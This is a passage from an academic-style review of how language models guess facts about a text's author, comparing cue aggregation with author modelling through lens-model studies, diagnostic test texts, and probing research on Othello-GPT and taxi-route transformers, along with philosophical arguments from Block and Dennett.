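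The invented C of 0.12 would therefore be ordinary for a human judge. This limits what we can conclude from a small C as well as from a large one. People can think about what others believe and want, yet a weighted sum of cues accounts for most of their accuracy in these tasks. A language model with a C near zero might likewise have a model of the author, but one that adds nothing to the accuracy of its guesses on those texts. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* makes a related complaint that this line of research came to concentrate on how accurate judges are and neglected the process behind their judgements.

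### Lens model studies of language models

Researchers have begun to apply the lens model to language models. Härtel gave 406 LinkedIn profiles to Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and asked it twice to rate each person's personality and intelligence. The ratings correlated with test scores at 0.24 for intelligence and 0.20 for openness and extraversion. They did not reliably track less visible traits.

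Härtel then compared the ratings with 32 coded features of the profiles. Copilot used these cues with some consistency and was somewhat sensitive to the valid ones, which seems to explain why it did better than chance. It also relied too heavily on some cues and rated people too favourably. For some traits, its ratings differed greatly between the two rounds, with a correlation as low as 0.31. These results suggest that Copilot's modest success came largely from ordinary cue use, though a LinkedIn profile, mostly a list of jobs and skills, offers less to interpret than an essay.

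*Represented but misread* found that models can be less accurate than chance because they weight cues in the wrong direction. The texts were German group-chat messages written either by students or by language models told to sound like private chat. After being trained as assistants, most of the open models in the study took long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI writing, but in these messages the students used long words and adjectives more than the AI did. For four of the models, G was between −0.49 and −0.61, so the linear part of their accuracy was negative. The paper suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate.

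That study was about whether an AI had written a text, not about a person's age or personality, and it reports G but not C. It still shows why C should not be interpreted on its own. A model with a strongly negative G could have a fairly high C and still give mostly wrong answers.

Two other projects use the lens model mainly to compare cue weights. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how organisations and language models weight the same cues, and a 2025 conference talk, *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments*, proposed an extended lens model for comparing the cues that people and AI systems use.

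### What a guess adds to a word-count score

Psychologists say that a new test has incremental validity if it improves a prediction that already uses the older tests. Here the older test would be the best available word-count score, and the new one would be the language model's guess. Researchers would predict the hidden fact from the score alone, then from the score and the guess together, and compare the accuracy of the two predictions on new authors.

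This is closely related to the lens model. When a linear regression gains one more predictor, the share of variation it explains rises by

C² × (1 − R_e²)

In the worked example the gain is about 0.011, which raises the share from 0.160 to 0.171 and the correlation from 0.40 to 0.41. A study with enough authors could detect it, but it would be too small to notice in practice.

A language model can be less accurate than a word-count classifier and still improve on the classifier's predictions when the two are combined. GPT-4's ratings of Facebook users correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.31 in Peters and Matz's study, and Park and colleagues' word-based predictions reached 0.41. Suppose both figures held for the same users. If the ratings and the predictions correlated with each other at 0.76, GPT-4 would add nothing to the word-based predictions. If they correlated at 0.50, the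 two together would reach 0.43. The two studies tested different users, so we can't calculate this correlation or tell whether GPT-4 adds anything.

A search of recent papers found no study that adds a language model's guess to a word-count score, but some are similar. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) tested whether essays written in childhood help predict symptoms of depression much later in life. It fitted a model with six other variables, then added one text score at a time, including ratings by zero-shot language models.

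The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with symptoms gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without them. Guessing gives 0.50. The six variables reached 0.708 on one set of people, while a neural network trained on the essays reached 0.631 at best. In another comparison, a score from weighted word counts reached 0.624 on its own, and scores from two ready-made neural networks reached 0.586 and 0.634. The networks therefore had no clear advantage over word counts, at least for predicting a distant outcome that a child's essay can hardly reveal. The same procedure would work for attribute inference with a word-count score in place of the six variables.

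*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) tested whether LIWC's word categories improve systems that detect depression, and found little evidence of a stable gain in five collections of texts. The paper also warns that researchers need matched controls before they credit a gain to the psychological meaning of the added features. The same controls are needed when the added feature is a language model's guess, which might help only because it reflects text length.

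Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report the most favourable results for language models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude rate people's personalities from their own accounts of their thoughts and lives. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the ratings were strongly associated with people's self-ratings, and older methods of text analysis did not do nearly as well. The ratings also predicted stress, social behaviour and mental health diagnoses.

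This is a reason to expect that newer models, given revealing texts, would add something to a word-count score. How strong a reason it is depends on which older methods they were compared with. The Facebook studies showed that fixed word lists are much easier to beat than a regression trained on tens of thousands of people.

A language model's ratings can differ from word counts without being more accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, a study of daily stress, compared a language model's ratings with LIWC word counts for the same texts. The two correlated at 0.79 for references to other people but only 0.08 for anxiety. The model may have detected anxiety in passages that contain no anxious words, or it may have rated anxiety badly. We would need an independent measure of anxiety to know which.

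### Whether the two make the same mistakes

For attributes such as gender, researchers can also check whether a language model and a word-count classifier are wrong about the same people. Suppose the classifier guesses wrong for 200 of 1,000 authors and the language model for 150. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to guess wrong for 30 authors. If both guessed wrong for 110, κ would be 0.55. We calculate κ here from whether each guess was right instead of from the guesses themselves.

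A language model and a classifier can make many of the same mistakes without working in the same way, because some authors mislead most readers. The 16-year-old boy in the Dutch guessing game fooled most human players. Human readers therefore provide a useful baseline. From the published figures, agreement (κ) between the classifier and the readers' majority vote was about 0.30 in the Dutch game and 0.49 for Flekova and colleagues' raters. Combining those raters' votes with word counts made the predictions slightly more accurate. If a language model shared far more of a classifier's mistakes than a crowd of readers did on the same texts, that would suggest it relied on the same cues as the classifier.

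### Texts on which the explanations disagree

On most texts, adding up cues and understanding the author lead to the same guess, so even a large random sample may contain few texts that can tell the two explanations apart. Researchers can instead choose or write texts for which the explanations predict different answers. The examples in this table are invented.

| Case | Text | Adding up word cues | Modelling the author |
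|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted speech | She told the whole table "my husband burnt the rice again", and I had to laugh. | Probably a woman | Little evidence either way |
| Irony | Three days of team-building with eleven colleagues in one cabin. What a treat! I put my name down last. | Outgoing | Not very outgoing |
| Imitation | A man of 50 writes a story in the voice of a 15-year-old girl, with slang from his own youth. | A teenage girl | An adult writing as a teenager |
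| Contradicted stereotype | A long post about online shooting games mentions "my grandson" once. | Under 30 | Over 50 |
| New population | Members of a men's knitting club discuss wool and patterns. | Mostly women | Men |

Every such text needs a paired version in which the obvious answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could pass by always giving the less obvious answer. Swapping "she" and "I" in the quotation keeps the same words but makes the writer the one with the husband, so a system that tracks who is speaking should now guess that a woman wrote it. In the irony example, changing "last" to "first" makes the enthusiasm sincere. The weights for those two words are unlikely to outweigh those for "treat" and "team", so a word counter should rate both writers as about equally outgoing.

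Irony is the only case in the table that depends mainly on the writer's attitude. A system can solve the others by tracking who said what and which facts apply to whom. Writers often signal irony with stock phrases such as "just what I needed", which a system could learn as single cues, so the test should avoid these phrases.

It also helps to ask the model one question about the cue ("Who has the husband?") and another about the author. If the model correctly says whose husband it is but still guesses that the writer is a woman, it has understood the sentence but not used it to judge the author, which the wrong guess alone wouldn't show. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 language models on 500 scenarios and found a clear gap between identifying a piece of evidence and using it in a judgement.

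#### Imitators

A good imitation can fool an excellent reader, so the test is fair only if the text contains some trace of the real writer, such as the outdated slang. The word-count classifier should also be trained only on sincere texts, because one trained on labelled imitations can learn the word patterns typical of imitations.

The German chat messages are close to such a test, with language models as the imitators. Four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written each message, and none labelled more than 16% of the AI messages correctly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages themselves. People in a separate experiment could tell the AI messages from the human ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, and so could classifiers trained on short runs of words. The commercial models mostly accepted the imitations as human writing, as a simple cue counter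 would.

The models' confidence ratings were more informative than their labels. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it had picked up signs of AI writing even though it kept answering "human". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34.

The same paper used genuine and deceptive hotel reviews. A classifier trained on word frequencies separated them with an AUC of about 0.96, while six open models, asked directly, scored only 0.50 to 0.73. The models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, which didn't help, and made no use of how often the writer used words like "I" and "my", the most useful cue on the researchers' list. None of this suggests that the models detected deception by modelling the writer's mind. But they were fairly small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models might do better.

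#### Authors who don't fit the stereotype

A classifier that adds up word cues should misjudge the grandparent who plays shooting games. Suppose that the writer is equally likely to be under 30 or over 50, that "my grandson" is 100 times as common among the older group, and that each of ten gaming words is 1.5 times as common among the younger one. Together the gaming words favour the younger group by about 58 to 1, so the classifier still gives a 63% chance that the writer is over 50. With five more gaming words, the chance falls to 19%. A system that had inferred that the writer has a grandson should still judge the writer to be over 50, however many gaming words the text contains.

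Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes made this kind of mistake when users stated their gender and then talked about interests associated with another gender. The model itself might still have answered correctly if asked the user's gender.

#### New genres and populations

A nurse has the same job whether she is writing tweets, emails or film reviews. If a model has a stable picture of the author, its guesses about her should agree across all three. A word counter that learned its weights from tweets may lose most of its accuracy on other texts, as the classifiers trained on PAN texts and blogs did.

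A test of transfer should therefore use several kinds of writing by the same people and measure both how accurate the guesses are for each kind and how well they agree across kinds. Agreement isn't enough, because a model could repeat the same wrong guess whenever a person used a favourite phrase. Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment also showed that some cues survive a change of wording, so even a word counter's guesses may partly agree across genres.

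*Represented but misread* tested transfer by adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. The model became better at spotting AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on the chat messages became systematically wrong and closely followed the output of a probe fitted to news texts. The extra training had taught the model to use cues that are valid in news but misleading in chat, so it failed in the same way a word counter would.

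A zero-shot model may also have this problem, even though nobody trained it on one collection, because its training data contain far more writing by some groups than by others. Peters and Matz found smaller errors for women and younger people on several personality traits, and suggested that either the training data or differences in how people express themselves online might be the cause. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the model with human readers of the same posts. If the readers were also less accurate about men and older people, those groups' posts probably revealed less.

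## Whether cue aggregation and author modelling are alternatives

Adding up cues and modelling the author can both explain how a language model guesses facts about an author, because a system could add up cues to build a model of the author. People who argue about how language models make these guesses usually treat the two as rival explanations.

### From one label to a person in a situation

Even naive Bayes can infer a hidden fact about an author, which gives it a model of the author, though one that contains only that fact. It treats the label as a cause of the words, infers the label from the words it has seen, and can then use the label to predict other words. Suppose that 2% of the people on a forum are nurses, that 30% of nurses' posts and 1% of other people's mention a ward, and that 40% of nurses' posts and 2% of other people's mention patients. (All the numbers in these examples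 are invented.) Seeing "ward" raises the probability that a nurse wrote the post from 2% to 38%, which in turn raises the probability that the post mentions patients from about 3% to 16%.

A richer system would represent several attributes and how they go together. Separate classifiers might give the same writer a 60% chance of being under 20 and a 60% chance of having grandchildren. Hardly anyone under 20 has grandchildren, so the two chances can't add up to much more than 100%, and the richer system would have to lower at least one of them. It could also use facts from outside the text. If we told it that the writer was a surgeon, it would raise its estimate of her income, whereas a separate income classifier would give the same answer as before because the words hadn't changed.

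A still richer system would represent what causes people to write as they do. Suppose 20% of writers are habitual complainers, 10% work nights, and the two traits are unrelated. People in either group complain of tiredness in 80% of their posts, and everyone else does so in 5%. A complaint raises the chance that the writer is a habitual complainer from 20% to 62%. If the writer also mentions working nights, the chance falls back to 20%, because the night shift is enough to explain the complaint. Naive Bayes would stay at 62%, because night work is equally common among habitual complainers and other people and so gets a weight of zero.

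A full table of how often temperament, night work and complaints occur together would also give the right answer of 20%. But the table can't show what would happen if the hospital moved a writer to the day shift. In real data, people who work nights might complain more because the work tires them or because gloomy people choose it. Either explanation could produce the same table, but the move should cheer the writer up only if the first is true. A causal model has to include one of these explanations. If it also includes what the writer wants, it can predict how she would describe the same shift to her manager.

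The steps from a single label to a causal model differ mostly in degree, but there is a reasonable place to draw a line. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of whatever produced the input. A single scale can meet this definition, since the paper's examples include a unit that tracked whether an Amazon reviewer was pleased, which it describes as a model of the writer's state of mind.

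However, the model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not extract it directly from the input. A word-count classifier fails this condition because its score is a weighted sum of the words it receives. An age estimate that depends on who is older than whom could meet it.

Li and colleagues use tables of which words tend to occur near each other to show why the condition matters. These tables contain a rough linear record of gender and of which capital belongs to which country, so a probe that finds such facts in a network's activations may only be finding what was already in the data. Garg tested for the same problem by comparing probes with word counts.

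This definition is deliberately easy to meet. It doesn't require a network to predict the results of actions, and Li and colleagues describe the causal models of cognitive science as a very strong kind of world model. They also suspect that general-purpose systems have at most "local" models, which work only for some inputs. For example, a language model might represent a diary's author in detail but a recipe's author hardly at all.

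### People work from cues too

People also have to judge strangers from cues, as in the lens model. In the psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model, which W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* summarises for students, accurate personality judgement has four requirements. The person has to do something relevant to the trait (relevance) where the judge can observe it (availability), and the judge has to notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilisation). For example, someone who has only read a woman's film reviews can't know that she meets every deadline at work. A lack of available cues may also explain why neither ChatGPT nor human raters could infer much from the Czech letters.

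People seem to know roughly how informative many cues are. Funder and Sneed had strangers watch videotapes of people and describe their personalities. Other participants rated how informative each of 62 behaviours was about each of the Big Five traits. These ratings predicted how the strangers used the behaviours, and closely matched how the behaviours correlated with descriptions by people who knew the person on the tape.

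People can also make useful judgements from brief samples of behaviour, which Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal called "thin slices". In experiments they published in 1993, strangers rated teachers after watching silent clips that lasted less than half a minute. The ratings predicted how the teachers' own students evaluated them at the end of term.

People use cues and still model minds, so a language model's reliance on cues doesn't show that it isn't modelling authors. This doesn't refute the more careful version of the cue-aggregation reading, which claims that a language model only adds the cues up. Funder's model can't settle that claim, because "utilisation" could mean a weighted sum or a chain of reasoning about why someone acted as they did. People probably do both. Someone who judges a teacher from a silent clip may be adding up smiles and nods, and the same person can work out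 that the teacher doesn't yet know the projector is broken.

### Why the method still matters

Two systems might give the same answers by such different methods that we would want to describe the systems differently. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argues against using the Turing test to define intelligence. A judge in that test exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

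Block points out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Block then imagines a machine that can respond sensibly to anything a judge types for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the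 programmers did all the thinking.

He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own ability.

Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from human minds, and he excludes only certain kinds of processing. By the same reasoning, a language model could model authors without doing it the way people do.

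Block's argument shows that method matters, but not that adding up cues is the wrong method. A word-count classifier doesn't look up stored answers, since its weights also work on new texts. Block accepts that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. He also admits he can't say exactly what kind of "richness" his imaginary machine lacks.

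No real system could work like that machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system has to generalise from what it has learned, and different ways of generalising eventually lead to different answers.

A more practical reason to keep the distinction is that methods with similar scores on familiar texts can differ more on new ones. The neural network RoBERTa was only slightly better than logistic regression at guessing a writer's gender on the PAN texts, but its lead was much larger on blogs, which were new to both. This doesn't show that RoBERTa modelled the bloggers.

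### The dispute over Othello

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that learn the board game Othello. The Othello case is easier to study because the hidden "world" is a board with 64 squares, and a short program can calculate its true state. Two players take turns placing black or white discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

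Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of the squares played, never a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The second model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

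They then used small nonlinear probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they edited its activations until the probe's reading of a square changed. Judged by the edited board, the network's new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

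Linear probes had failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes trained with those labels could read the board, and simple vector arithmetic could control the network's moves. A probe for an author's income or personality could fail for the same reason, if a language model sorts people into different categories from those in the questionnaire.

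*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network worked out the board using many rules that each covered a small part of it. Under one rule, if someone plays on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. These rules seem to make the board weaker evidence that the network had learned more than surface patterns.

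The network seemed to choose legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corner moves are impossible at the start of a game. The best guess in the report was that the network had learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", though the results didn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

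The two findings are compatible, because many unreliable rules can together produce an accurate board. The probes and edits showed that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, while the later analysis examined how it works out the board's state.

One reader of the report also questioned whether a bag of heuristics is so different from an algorithm. A program that checks every square for legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated checks if it ran them all at once. Othello-GPT has to do much of its work in parallel, because following a game move by move can take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's local rules, they might amount to one algorithm.

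The disagreement has continued. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how a model learns instead of what it encodes, and concluded that its Othello model relied on heuristics rather than the state of the board. Both could again be right, because a network might encode the board but not use it when learning something new.

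Likewise, a language model could both add up word cues and model the author. Tracing how it estimated the writer's occupation might reveal only cue aggregation. But if an experimenter edited that estimate and the language model's advice changed, this would show that it had a model of the author, though a very simple one.

### A good map and wrong turns

A network can also make bad mistakes despite having a good model. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate one suggested legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was a tangle. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi off its course. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the true map.

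In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. For 99.6% of the intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect this from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the represented position, the network usually chose the turn that suited the new position.

The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so on unfamiliar routes it sometimes mixed up two intersections and suggested a turn that didn't exist. Continually strengthening the pattern for the correct position raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

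To find the way, the network needed a separate estimate of the direction to the destination as well as a map. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this estimate, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places. They suggest studying "world modeling" as a set of abilities that can develop unevenly, instead of asking whether a network has a world model.

This makes a language model's mistakes about authors harder to interpret. If it mistakes a grandfather who plays shooting games for a teenager, it may have no model of him, or it may have one and fail to use it. But we can't assume the second explanation for every mistake. Beckmann and colleagues could attribute wrong turns to losing track of position because they had already found the map and could compare it with the real streets, but nobody has a comparable map of an author's mind.

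### Whether a model is real if it predicts well

Another way to settle the matter is to ask which description is more useful. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people's beliefs are real in much the way that centres of gravity are. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it is useful for predicting how the object will move.

Dennett makes this more precise with pictures of 900 black and white dots. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form alternating bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. The bars can therefore be real even if many dots don't fit them.

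By this test, the model of the author is a real pattern in what a language model does if saying "it takes the writer for a nurse" lets us predict its guess about her income, its advice and its next sentence, without tracing billions of parameters. The same words could describe an occupation classifier, but they would predict only its one answer. On this test, too, the two systems differ largely in degree.

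Dennett would consider the pattern no less real if a bag of heuristics produced it. He thinks the order we see in people's beliefs may be the "statistical effect of very many concrete minutiae" rather than a reflection of an orderly process in the brain.

Jerry Fodor wanted more than useful predictions. As Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* explains, Fodor held that the internal states that cause behaviour must divide up roughly as our talk of beliefs and desires does. Someone who agreed with Fodor would want to find where the network's activations represent the writer as a nurse, and see the advice change when an experimenter changed the job represented there. The experiments on Llama come close to this for age and gender, but not for an author's beliefs or aims.

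Block's machine is a harder case for the prediction test. We could predict its replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha would say, so by the test alone, the machine would have her opinions. Anyone who finds this absurd needs to add a condition on how the system produces its answers.

The test may also accept too many patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. They interpret her beliefs differently and sometimes bet against each other, yet both win money in the long run. He accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. The same could be true of "it adds up cues" and "it has a model of the author" if each predicted a language model's guesses fairly well but was wrong about different ones.

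Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's view is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test. On this test, a physical system contains a pattern only to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This is another reason to prefer linear probes for language models, because they are very simple translations.

Unlike Brown and Jones, who have to bet on whatever Ella happens to do next, researchers can write texts for which the two descriptions give different predictions, such as the complaint from someone who works nights or the student's post that quotes her grandmother. If one description repeatedly gave better predictions on such texts, researchers would have a good reason to prefer it, whatever they thought about the reality of patterns.
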